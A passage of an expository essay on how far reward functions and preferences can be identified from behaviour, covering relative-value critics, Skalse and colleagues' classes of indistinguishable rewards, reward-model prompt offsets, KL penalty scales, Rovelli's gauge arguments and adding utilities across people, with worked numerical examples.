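Inspecting a system's internals also can't reveal a quantity that the system doesn't use. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state, and adjust the policy towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) replaces the usual critic with one that takes two states and estimates only the difference between their values.

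The cleaning robot shows how one can learn a difference without learning either value. Compare a robot in the kitchen with one in the hall. In the first step, the kitchen robot earns 2 and the hall robot earns nothing. With probability 0.8 the hall robot then gets into the kitchen and the difference disappears. Otherwise it remains, discounted by 0.9. The difference D therefore satisfies

D = 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × D,

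which gives D ≈ 2.44. This is the gap between the two values, 20 and about 17.56, but neither number appears in the calculation. Höftmann and colleagues prove that repeating this kind of update leads to the true differences for any fixed policy. They call the missing level a gauge freedom, because shaping with the same potential in every state shifts all the values equally.

PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, achieved a higher average score with the new critic than in its standard version on 30 of 49 Atari video games. It did much worse on some games, but it clearly doesn't need absolute values to learn to play.

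The method needs one number per state when it adjusts the policy. One way to get it is to set the value of the first state in each stretch of play to zero, a choice known as gauge fixing. The choice doesn't change the average adjustment, but a bad one adds noise, which grows with the square of the neglected value when that value is large. Höftmann and colleagues therefore compare the starting states with each other and set the levels accordingly.

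Someone who opened up this critic could still find a number for each state that looks like an absolute value, but the level of that number means nothing. The critic turns each state into a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other and takes a weighted sum of the result. If we apply the same weights to a single state's list, we get a number for that state alone. Adding the same constant to every state's number would not change the critic's output, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

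In Kirin's (2026) *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, a linear probe on a language model's activations picked the reply that a person had preferred in about 61 percent of new pairs. Applying the probe to the difference between two replies gives the same result as scoring each reply and subtracting, so the probe cannot show whether the network stores a value for each reply or only comparisons between them. The utilities that Gilg and colleagues fitted to choices between tasks also have an arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to all of them would change the constant in their probe but not the preference vector.

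Games that end are a special case. A finished game has a value of zero by definition, so the difference in value between a mid-game state and a finished game is the value of the mid-game state, which the new critic doesn't supply. Höftmann and colleagues instead use the last state before the end, whose value is approximately its final reward. From that value and the learned differences, one could calculate a value for every other state.

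A system that can choose between continuing and stopping may therefore use stopping as a reference point, and we could look for that comparison in its mechanism. "It values X" could then mean that the system rates X above stopping. If no part of the system compares its options with such a point, a complete account of its mechanism won't contain a zero point either.

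## Which observations count as evidence of an objective

People who agree that equivalent reward functions describe one objective can still disagree about what makes reward functions equivalent. If they only need to have the same best policies, much of a reward function is conventional. Less of it is conventional if they must also imply the same frequency of mistakes or the same preferences between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues worked out what follows from each choice.

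### Classes of indistinguishable rewards

Skalse and colleagues represent each kind of evidence as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would end up with after studying a system in a known environment for unlimited time. Two reward functions belong to the same class if they yield the same data, in which case no further data of that kind could distinguish them.

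Suppose the observer of the cleaning robot knows that the reward is 1 for cleaning the hall and 0 for trying to move, but doesn't know the reward for cleaning the kitchen. If the robot always follows its best policy and tries the door, the observer learns only that the kitchen reward is more than about 1.14. If it were lower, the robot would do better to stay in the hall. Kitchen rewards of 2 and 3 are therefore in the same class.

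A Boltzmann-rational robot sometimes takes the worse action. The log odds of one action over another are the difference in their values times the inverse temperature, so the robot's choices are noisier when the inverse temperature is low. With an inverse temperature of 1, the robot in the hall tries the door 68 percent of the time when the reward in the kitchen is 2, and 84 percent of the time when it is 3. Because these frequencies differ, the observer can now tell the two rewards apart.

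In each state, a Boltzmann-rational robot takes the best action most often. Anyone who knows its policy can therefore work out the best policy, but can't do the reverse. Skalse and colleagues call the Boltzmann-rational policy strictly less ambiguous than the best policy. This relation orders kinds of evidence by how they divide possible objectives into classes, from finest to coarsest.

Some kinds of evidence cannot be ranked by how much they reveal about an objective. Giving the cleaning robot a reward of 3 for getting through the door and −12 for failing, instead of 0 either way, changes the returns of single runs but not the expected return of any action. Potential shaping with zero potential at the starting states changes the expected returns from later states but not the return of any complete run. An observer with both expected returns and the returns of complete runs can therefore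 rule out more reward functions than an observer with only one of them.

In the table below, "redistribution" means a change that alters the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps their average, as in the door example. A "run" is a whole course of events from a starting state, and a "fragment" is any finite stretch of events, including a single step or none.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | What remains open |
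|---|---|---|
| Best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Nearly everything except which actions are best |
| Boltzmann-rational policy, with a known inverse temperature | Shaping and redistribution | The level of value in each state, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to steps the system can never reach | When along the way the reward arrives, and one overall constant |
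| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps | Nothing about the steps that can happen |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible steps and rescaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves 0 at 0 | At least the unit, and at most everything but the order and sign of the rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of runs | At least rescaling and whatever noisy comparisons of runs cannot detect; nobody has the full list | At least the timing, the constant and the unit |
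| Preferences between lotteries over runs | Rescaling and whatever noisy comparisons of runs cannot detect | The timing, the constant and the unit |

The last row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem stated in terms of rewards. The zero and unit of the return are arbitrary. Changing the zero corresponds to shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changing the unit corresponds to rescaling the reward.

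The first row assumes that the system takes every best action some of the time, so that the observer can infer that the actions it never takes are worse. Without that assumption, a reward of 0 everywhere fits any policy. Even with it, two reward functions can share all their best policies but rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such reward functions exist in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. So if the system ends up pursuing neither X nor Y, "It values X more than Y" may be conventional for someone who looks only at ideal behaviour.

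Engineers can use the same ordering to check whether their evidence is good enough for a given purpose. If they only need a best policy for the environment where they collected the data, they can use any evidence in the table except noiseless comparisons. For example, one action might return 5 for certain, while another has even odds of the worst possible return, 0, or the best one. If the best return is 9, the gamble has an expected return of 4.5, so the safe action is better. If the best return is 20, the gamble has an expected return of 10, so the gamble is better. The three returns have the same order in both cases, so noiseless comparisons of them can't show which action is better.

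### What mistakes reveal

A judge who makes mistakes can give an observer more information about the returns than one who doesn't. At the fork, the left path has a return of 9 and the right path 5. A judge who never errs picks the left path every time, whether its return is 9 or 6. A Boltzmann-rational judge with an inverse temperature of 0.5 picks it 88 percent of the time when its return is 9 and 62 percent of the time when it is 6. The gap between the returns determines how often this judge errs, so the observer can calculate the gap from the error rate.

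Skalse and colleagues stress that this works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and the observer sees each comparison many times. If a judge presses the wrong button in one comparison out of ten, however different the options are, the judge's choices don't show how much better one option is than the other. With lotteries, the observer doesn't have to rely on mistakes, because the experimenter sets the odds.

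Comparisons of fragments seem to provide even more information, since they can distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. One of the fragments is empty: nothing happens in it, and its return is 0. If a judge with an inverse temperature of 1 prefers a single step of kitchen cleaning to the empty fragment 88 percent of the time, the log odds are about 2, and so is the reward for that step. The empty fragment therefore fixes the zero of the reward function, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

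Comparisons of fragments can remove the freedom to shape the reward only if we already know whether the judge counts the rewards expected after a fragment ends. Suppose the first step on the left path gives a reward of 0 and leads to a reward of 10, while the first step on the right path gives 5 and leads to no further reward. A judge who counts only the rewards within the fragment prefers the right step. A judge who also counts later rewards prefers the left step, by 9 to 5 after discounting. Both judges can have the same objective. An observer who mistook the second judge for the first would infer a shaped reward function that gives 0 throughout the left path, and −4 and then 0 on the right path.

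### The noise level as a measuring rod

According to the table, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the scale of the reward, but this is because the observer already knows the inverse temperature. If we double the robot's rewards to 2 for the hall and 4 for the kitchen, and halve the inverse temperature to 0.5, the robot still tries the door 68 percent of the time, because only the product of reward and inverse temperature affects its behaviour.

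Setting the inverse temperature to 1 is a convention, like choosing a standard rod for measuring length. It makes the unit of reward the difference in return at which the odds of choosing the better action are about 2.7 to 1. Nobody could discover that this unit was wrong, just as nobody could discover that the rod in Paris wasn't a metre long when the metre was defined by it. Comparisons made in the unit are factual, however. An observer who doesn't know the inverse temperature can still find that the robot's log odds of choosing the better action are about five times as large in the kitchen as in the hall.

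The observer must make a further choice to get from there to the rewards, because shaping is still undetectable. If the observer sets the reward for trying to move to 0 in both rooms, the reward for cleaning the kitchen must be twice the reward for cleaning the hall. Economists commonly set the payoff of one reference action to zero in this way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one such normalisation from econometrics and another from machine learning. A normalisation gives everyone the same numbers, but the factor of two is then partly a result of the normalisation.

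Skalse and Abate study misspecification, meaning false assumptions about how a system turns rewards into behaviour. They prove that if an observer assumes Boltzmann-rationality, a wrong inverse temperature is the only error that still lets the observer rank all policies correctly. For example, if the observer assumes an inverse temperature of 1 and the true figure is 3, the inferred rewards will be three times too large, but the ranking will be correct. If the observer instead assumes that the system always acts optimally, no error is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

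The strength of the preferences that researchers infer from a language model's choices depends on a convention, the level of noise they assume. When a model answers a question by choosing between two tokens, the sampling software divides the tokens' scores by a temperature setting before it draws one, so halving the temperature doubles the log odds. Researchers who didn't know about the change and still assumed the same level of noise would conclude that all the model's preferences had become twice as strong.

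A rod is useful only if it keeps its length when we carry it around, and Reichenbach argued that this is itself a convention. The corresponding assumption here is that the noise level is the same for every choice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops it. People comparing two answers have limited attention, so a comparison can be hard because the answers are about equally good or because the difference is difficult to notice, as with a subtle error in a fluent text. In Xing's model, the log odds that a person prefers the first answer are

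ℓ = η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention that this comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first answer. If people choose each answer about half the time, Δ may be small or β may be.

If β is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, it only rescales the reward, and nobody can detect it, like one of Reichenbach's universal forces. If β varies between comparisons, it usually leaves a trace. Suppose three answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.1 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C and 0.05 for A against C. The log odds, which are β times the difference in reward, are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The better answer still wins more often than not in every pairing, but if the log odds were differences between scores, the figure for A against C would have to be 0.1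 + 0.5 = 0.6. Xing proves that some set of scores fits the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

When the condition fails, engineers can still fit the scores that come closest to matching the data. If they use equal numbers of each comparison in the example, the scores will wrongly rank B above A, however much data they collect, because B wins about 55 percent of its comparisons overall and A wins 52.5 percent.

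Xing applied the loop test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models, and found that the sums differ from zero by more than sampling noise can explain, so no single scale of quality reproduces those votes. Varying attention is one possible cause. Another is pooling votes from people with different tastes, which can produce the same pattern even if each voter is consistent.

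Passing the test doesn't show what the scores measure. If everyone has a consistent bias towards concise answers, the loops still add up to zero and the fitted reward includes the bias. Xing proves that no method of analysis can generally separate reward, attention and defaults using comparisons alone. Other observations help separate them. In a second dataset, in which people made perceptual judgements about stimuli such as images and sounds, response times gave information about the size of the gap that single choices didn't, and gaze behaved like a default.

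A similar trade-off between rewards and habits arises for artificial learners. Engineers often train a system to collect reward while penalising it for departing from a prior policy. For a language model, this prior is usually the model before fine-tuning. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) shows that one can replace the prior with any other that gives every action some chance, and compensate exactly by changing the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot's prior gives its two actions equal chances, and its inverse temperature is 1. The robot behaves just like one whose prior is to clean 80 percent of the time, but which gets 0.47 less reward for cleaning and 0.92 more for trying to move. Whether we say that the robot likes cleaning or is in the habit of it depends on which prior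 we take as the baseline. We can't tell from the finished policy which prior the engineers used, though we may be able to tell from the training records.

### Discounting and other assumptions

A policy depends on the reward, the discount factor and the system's beliefs about what its actions lead to. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), we can't recover all three from the policy without further restrictions. The log odds between two actions give only the difference in their values. To infer more, we have to treat something as known. In tennis, for example, we can reasonably assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and then infer the server's beliefs from how they serve.

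Getting the inverse temperature wrong only changes the unit, but getting the discount factor slightly wrong can do much more harm. Suppose the cleaning robot's discount factor is 0.9 and we shape its rewards with a potential of 1,000 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen. The robot behaves the same with the original and the shaped rewards, so an observer who assumes a factor of 0.89 will infer the same rewards in both cases. With a factor of 0.89, however, the change amounts to harmless shaping plus a bonus of (0.9 − 0.89) × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in the hall, which makes staying in the hall for ever the best policy. The inferred rewards therefore can't be close to both the original and the shaped rewards.

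Skalse and Abate show more generally that, however small the error in the discount factor, for some reward functions the inferred function is at least about half the maximum STARC distance from the true one. The same is true of errors in the transition dynamics. These results describe the worst case, and a potential of 1,000 would be strange for a robot whose rewards are 1 and 2. If we have reason to think that the true rewards aren't so extreme, a small error may do little damage. But that is a further assumption about the system's objective, and its behaviour doesn't support it.

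Psychologists often find that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t), fits people's behavior better than discounting by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

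There are at least three things such a person might do:

- A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and goes home without buying anything.

With a constant discount factor, the three always coincide. Any other discounting rule can lead to reversals like this one. So even if we know the rewards completely, we can't say whether the person prefers exercising to going home, because they do before the purchase and don't after it.

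Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of these agents in tasks that always end. The behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to a modified form of shaping, which raises or lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. This shaping depends on the agent's discounting rule. In almost any environment, the inferred reward is therefore too ambiguous to determine what would be best under constant discounting, unless constant discounting and the agent's rule give the same relative weight to the next step. Engineers who hope to learn what people want from their inconsistent behaviour, and then build an assistant that pursues it consistently, would need evidence other than the behaviour.

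### A separate zero for every prompt

Reward models for language models learn from a narrower kind of comparison, between two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only differences in scores matter, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that one can therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing how well the model fits the human choices. For example, one could add 10 to the scores of all answers to a question about cooking and subtract 3 from the scores of all answers to a question about tax.

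In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the starting state, and these offsets are shaping with a different potential for each starting state. For noisy comparisons of runs, the table allows only a single potential for all starting states, because Skalse and colleagues assume that people also compare runs with different starts. Labelers rarely compare responses to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good answer about tax. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes more generally that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar comparisons connect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on human feedback can produce useful policies, but that the reward it relies on is only partially identified and depends on which comparisons people made.

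The offsets don't matter for choosing the best answer to a given prompt, but they do if engineers use the scores to filter answers to many prompts, for instance to select training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all the answers with six reward models and kept the top 30 percent by each model's scores. The kept answers had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

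The researchers then generated other answers to each prompt and subtracted their average score from the scores of the rated answers. This does not change the ranking within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. For the model with the largest loss, half of the selected answers changed. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced.

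Three of the six models had learned from pairwise comparisons, which any offsets would have fitted equally well, and two of these three had the largest losses. Their offsets must therefore have contained information about quality that the comparisons didn't require. This is probably because a single network scores all prompts, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt affects its scores for others.

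Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models with and without evidence about the offsets. All the models learned from the differences between ratings for the same prompt. Some also learned each prompt's average rating, some learned averages shuffled between prompts, and some learned no averages. At the larger of two sizes, the models with the correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those without averages and 0.11 points higher than those with shuffled ones. The models without averages were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, getting 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3, so a benchmark that makes only such comparisons would have favoured them.

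So the offsets are conventional if comparisons within a prompt are the only evidence, but not if ratings count too. Using ratings assumes that a 3 for a poem means the same as a 3 for tax advice. In this dataset, a different annotator may have rated each answer, so a 3 also has to mean the same from one annotator to another.

Other researchers have looked for ways to fix the unit as well as the zero. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a model in which the unit and the reward differences aren't jointly identifiable from comparison scores. It proves that one can recover both if each comparison comes with a known margin for how much better the preferred answer is, which sets the unit, and if the comparisons connect the answers in a suitable way.

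*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a model in which each answer has an average reward and a spread, to allow for disagreement between people. Preferences alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the reward scale, since they stay the same if we add one number to every average or multiply all the averages and spreads by one positive number. The paper proposes adding data on how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed thresholds. If we call the thresholds 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the first with a probability of 84 percent and the second with a probability of 50 percent, its average reward and its spread, measured as a standard deviation, must both be 1. Thermometer makers did much the same when they assigned 0 and 100 degrees to the freezing and boiling points of water.

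Fixing a reward's zero and unit still doesn't determine how it divides into parts. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) examines a model in which people's comparisons depend on several objectives at once. With two objectives, suitably varied comparisons determine both objectives but not which is which. With three or more, there are infinitely many ways to rotate the objectives into one another that predict the same comparisons. An engineer who labels three learned components "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" therefore needs evidence beyond the comparisons to support those labels.

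## Whether redundant parts matter when environments change or objectives combine

Skalse and colleagues define classes of indistinguishable rewards for one system in one known environment. Two reward functions in the same class may become distinguishable when someone moves the system to a new environment or combines its objective with another. Physicists have debated a similar possibility for the gauge freedom of electromagnetism.

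### Two fleets of spaceships

In *Why Gauge?* (2013), Carlo Rovelli points out that physicists count only the fields as real when they describe the electromagnetic field alone, but use the potentials when they write down how it acts on matter. He concludes that gauge-dependent quantities, such as the potentials, are "handles" through which one system couples to another.

Imagine a world that contains only three spaceships in a line, which can measure the distances between them. We can describe this world with three positions, but shifting all three by the same amount changes nothing measurable, even if the shift varies over time. The laws determine how the two distances between neighbours change, but not the positions themselves. Someone who dislikes redundancy can therefore describe the world with just the two distances.

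Now a fleet of four alien ships arrives, with three distances of its own. Together, the seven ships have six distances, one more than the 2 + 3 they had as separate fleets. In general, fleets of N and M ships have N − 1 and M − 1 distances when they are apart and N + M − 1 when they meet. The additional distance is the gap between the last ship of one fleet and the first ship of the other. We can calculate it by subtracting one ship's position from the other's, but if we kept only the distances within each fleet, we have to add it separately.

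Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, gives a real example from general relativity. The position of a black hole in an otherwise empty universe is pure gauge, yet actual black holes have positions relative to their galaxies. Rovelli accepts describing the world by invariant quantities alone, because we can always enlarge the system to include whatever it couples to, but objects that this hides how the parts fit together. *Gauging the Boundary in Field-space* (2019) agrees that the distances within each fleet are not enough to describe the coupling.

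Teh (2013), in *Some remarks on Rovelli's 'Why Gauge?'*, accepts the main point but argues that real gauge theories differ from the parable. To count the extra quantities that appear when two fleets meet, we have to be able to describe each fleet on its own. In electrodynamics the two "fleets" would be the electromagnetic field and charged matter. The matter has a phase, a kind of angle, at every point, and the gauge field provides the rule for comparing phases at different points. Physicists therefore cannot first count the independent quantities of the matter by itself and then see how many more appear when it meets the field. Measurement also differs, because in the parable one fleet serves as the reference for the other, whereas in electrodynamics one compares some matter with a standard sample of matter, and the gauge field only connects the two. The invariant quantities of electromagnetism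 also include sums around loops, which have no counterpart among ships in a line.

Teh repairs part of the analogy by starting from simpler matter, whose laws stay the same when we rotate all the phases by the same angle, but not when the angle varies from place to place. To couple this matter to the field, we have to let the angle vary. The need for coupling then does explain the gauge freedom, but less directly than in the parable. Guay (2017), in *Why gauge? Rovelli and Teh on electrodynamics*, offers a case from condensed matter physics in which Rovelli's claim seems to hold better.

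A related dispute concerns Galileo's ship. Sailors shut in the cabin cannot tell whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily, but someone on shore can. Gomes (2021), in *The role of representational conventions in assessing the empirical significance of symmetries*, argues that a symmetry of a part can make this kind of difference to the whole only if it changes the entire part in the same way, which excludes the local symmetries of gauge theory. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) adds that whether we should treat the ship's motion as gauge depends on what the observer can access and on how the ship interacts with its surroundings.

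Rewards meet the parable's requirement better than charged matter does. We can state one agent's objective without mentioning anyone else's, and we can write down a reward function without saying how likely each transition is. So it makes sense to ask what appears when we combine the objectives of several agents, or combine a reward function with transition probabilities.

### When the odds change

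A delivery robot can stay where it is, for a reward of 1, or take a lift that stops at the first or second floor with equal chance. Suppose that nothing after this step matters. The reward for taking the lift might be 4 if it stops at the first floor and 0 if it stops at the second, or the reverse, or 2 at either floor. The average is 2 in each case, so the robot takes the lift equally often under all three reward functions, and we can't tell from any record of its choices which one it has.

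Then a technician adjusts the lift so that it stops at the first floor 90 percent of the time. The ride is now worth 3.6, 0.4 or 2 under the first, second and third pairs of rewards, respectively. The robot should stay where it is under the second pair and still take the lift under the other two.

Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how wrong this can go. Take any reward function, any old and new transition dynamics, and any target number for each action in each state. Some other reward function is indistinguishable from the first under the old dynamics, and under the new dynamics its average reward hits the target for every action whose odds have changed. For the lift, the proof comes down to two equations. If the rewards for the two floors are x and y and the target is 100, we need

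0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 100,

which gives x = 124.5 and y = −120.5. There is always a solution, because the old and new odds are different. The result applies to evidence from the best policies, from Boltzmann-rational policies, and from anything else one could calculate from the expected returns of actions.

Skalse and Abate show that after even a tiny change to the dynamics in a single state, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour always include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to the maximum, which is the distance between exact opposites. Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three squares. Another gives −1 for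 the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse these signs for squares on the left, they give the same average reward for every move on the slippery grid. If the floor stops being slippery, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

Engineers face this problem when they learn a reward function in a simulation and use it in the real world, since no simulation matches the real odds exactly. But the theorems describe the worst case, and a small change in the odds does much damage only if the rewards are enormous. If the lift's chance of stopping at the first floor goes from 50 to 51 percent, the rewards must be 4,902 and −4,898 for a ride to be worth 100. An engineer who knows that every reward is between −10 and 10 can be sure the ride is still worth between 1.84 and 2.16. Skalse and Abate agree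 that limiting the possible rewards avoids some of the negative results, provided the true reward function falls within the limits and the learning method keeps to them.

The lift example also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward for a ride has to be the same whichever floor the lift reaches, only the pair (2, 2) is left. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction usually makes little difference when designing a task, because the designer can add states to carry the missing information. For someone trying to find out what a system wants, it is a substantive assumption and may be false, for example if the system is a robot delivering a parcel to the first floor, for which it matters where the lift stops.

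Nor does the restriction guarantee that a learned reward will transfer. The cleaning robot gets 1 for cleaning the hall, 2 for cleaning the kitchen and 0 for trying the door, which opens eight times in ten. It behaves exactly like a robot with these rewards:

| | Cleaning | Trying the door |
|---|---|---|
| In the hall | 1 | 14.4 |
| In the kitchen | 0 | −16.4 |

None of these rewards depends on whether the door opens. But if both robots are Boltzmann-rational with an inverse temperature of 1, and someone repairs the door so that it always opens, the original robot tries the door from the hall 69 percent of the time and the other robot tries it 61 percent of the time. The table comes from potential shaping, with a potential of 20 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, averaged over the old odds of getting through the door, so the average is wrong after the repair.

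### Shaping and a change of patience

Without the averaging, the same shaping is harmless whatever the odds of getting through the door, because it gives a bonus of 18 for actually getting into the kitchen and nothing for failing.

Changing the discount factor, however, can make shaping affect which action is best. At the fork, the left path pays 0 and then 10, and the right path pays 5 and then 0. With gamma at 0.9, the left path is worth 9, and shaping can turn its rewards into 9 and then 0 without changing that value. If gamma drops to 0.4, the left path is worth only 4 on the original rewards, less than the right path's 5, so the system should go right. On the shaped rewards the left path is still worth 9, so the system should go left.

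Shaping compensates for discounting at the old rate, so changing the discount factor leaves an error that grows with the size of the potential, as it does when an observer assumes the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate therefore get the same result as for dynamics. However close the two discount factors are, some pairs of reward functions that fit the behaviour under one are arbitrarily close to the maximum distance apart under the other. The only exception is an environment in which the system's actions don't affect where it goes.

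### A penalty gives the reward a scale

Doubling every reward makes no difference to a system that only maximises its return, but it matters if engineers also penalise the system for departing from a prior policy, which for a language model is called the reference model.

Suppose the model has to choose between two answers that the reference model gives equally often. The better answer has g more reward, the penalty has weight λ, and p is the probability that the model gives the better answer. Apart from a constant, training maximises

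p·g − λ[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

The bracket is zero when p is 1/2 and rises to about 0.69 when the model always gives the same answer. The best compromise has log odds of g/λ. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) derives the same rule for systems that get a bonus for keeping their choices random. When λ is 1, the model gives the better answer about 73 percent of the time if the gap is 1, and about 88 percent of the time if the gap is 2.

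Doubling the rewards can change which answer is more common. If the reference model gives the worse answer nine times in ten, a reward gap of 1.5 raises the better answer's share to 33 percent, and a gap of 3 raises it to 69 percent.

The penalty weight acts like the noise level of a Boltzmann-rational system, so if we double it along with the rewards, the model stays the same. The zero and unit of reward are still arbitrary, and the model depends on how much reward it takes to offset a given departure from the reference model. As the penalty weight shrinks towards zero, the model goes back to choosing the better answer almost every time, and the scale of the reward stops mattering.

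In practice somebody sets this exchange rate, often without thinking of it as a decision about values. An engineer who rescales a reward model to have a variance of 1, and then uses a standard penalty weight, has decided how far the model may drift from its reference in return for a typical improvement. The human comparisons used to train the reward model show how reliably people prefer one answer to another, but they don't contain information about this tradeoff, because nobody asked those people how heavily to penalize drift.

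### Adding up utilities

An assistant is planning a day out for Ana and Ben, and picks the outing with the highest total utility.

| Outing | Ana | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's utilities tripled | Total with Ana's utilities tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Museum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lake | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Whether they go to the lake, the museum or the park depends on the units, but tripling Ben's utilities changes none of his preferences, including those between lotteries. Adding 10 to all his utilities would raise every total by 10 and not change the choice. The zero points would matter only if the options differed in how many people counted towards the total.

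A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 seems to support adding utilities, but it doesn't determine which outing the assistant should choose. As Broome states it, suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences fit expected utility theory. Suppose also that the group is indifferent whenever everyone is, and prefers A to B whenever someone does and nobody prefers B. Then a sum of individual utilities can represent the group's preferences. The theorem establishes only that some choice of utility functions for Ana and Ben gives the right sum, and all three totals in the table meet Harsanyi's conditions.

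Rovelli's count applies here. Once we set aside the zero and the unit, one number describes Ana's preferences among lotteries over the three outings, the lake's position on her scale, which is six-tenths of the way from the museum to the park. One number also describes Ben's preferences. We need a third number, the ratio between Ana's unit and Ben's, to describe both of them and the assistant's combined objective.

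The third number differs from the gap between the fleets in where it comes from. Once the fleets are close enough, anyone with the right instrument can measure the gap, but no choice that Ana or Ben could make, alone or together, would reveal how their units compare. Rovelli also puts units in a different category. In a footnote in *Why Gauge?*, he calls the comparison of a quantity with a standard a weaker kind of relation and says that it has nothing to do with gauge invariance. Someone who believes that Ana's and Ben's desires have comparable strengths needs evidence other than their choices, such as their brain activity. Without it, the assistant's designer has to stipulate the ratio. The first two columns already use a common stipulation, which gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Awkwardly, this makes someone who hardly minds where they go count for as much as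 someone who cares a great deal.

Differences in belief also make preferences hard to combine. Broome explains that, in most proofs of Harsanyi's theorem, the same conditions can be met only if everyone agrees about the probability of every event. People usually disagree, so usually no group preferences meet the conditions. One response is to respect people's preferences about final outcomes but ignore their beliefs about how likely those outcomes are.

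That response requires a division between beliefs and values, which can't be inferred from the system's choices. Two descriptions of the farm system can imply the same choices in every case, including planting barley. In the first, the system thinks wet and dry years are equally likely and gives each tonne a utility of 1. In the second, it gives wet years a probability of 0.8 and each tonne a utility of 0.625 in a wet year and 2.5 in a dry one. Suppose a cooperative takes over the system's values but relies on an official forecast of even odds. With the first set of values, barley has an expected utility of 5 and sorghum 4.5, so the cooperative plants barley. With the second, barley still has an expected utility of 5 but sorghum has 7.5, so it plants sorghum.

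A realist will say that at most one of these crops reflects what the system valued. A constructivist has to accept that the cooperative's harvest depends on a convention, which makes it harder to say that the choice of description makes no difference. Broome raises the more general objection that a person's preferences about anything depend on their beliefs. For example, how much someone wants to swim depends on how likely they think they are to get a cramp. Broome considers this objection strong but not conclusive, because complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes whose value doesn't depend on any further beliefs.

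### Facts that nobody had tested

Whether something about the system had already settled a redundant part is more important than whether that part turns out to matter. Before the technician touched the lift, a robot with rewards of 4 and 0 would have kept riding if the odds shifted towards the first floor, while a robot with rewards of 0 and 4 would have stopped. The robots already differed, but the even odds hid the difference. The choice between the two reward assignments was a convention only relative to evidence from one environment.

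Nothing about Ana or Ben settled how to compare their utilities. The ratio the designer picks determines how much of Ben's satisfaction the assistant will give up for a given amount of Ana's, which is a fact about the assistant rather than about either of them. Similarly, the penalty weight the engineers choose sets the rate at which reward trades off against departure from the reference model. That rate is a fact about their training procedure, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the people whose comparisons they used.

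The timing of rewards is harder to classify. If an engineer can change the discount factor without changing the system's objective, then the two descriptions of the fork predict different behaviour, and the engineer can test which is right. But one could equally count the discount factor as part of the objective. A less patient system would then have a different objective, and its behaviour would be no evidence about when the patient system got its reward.

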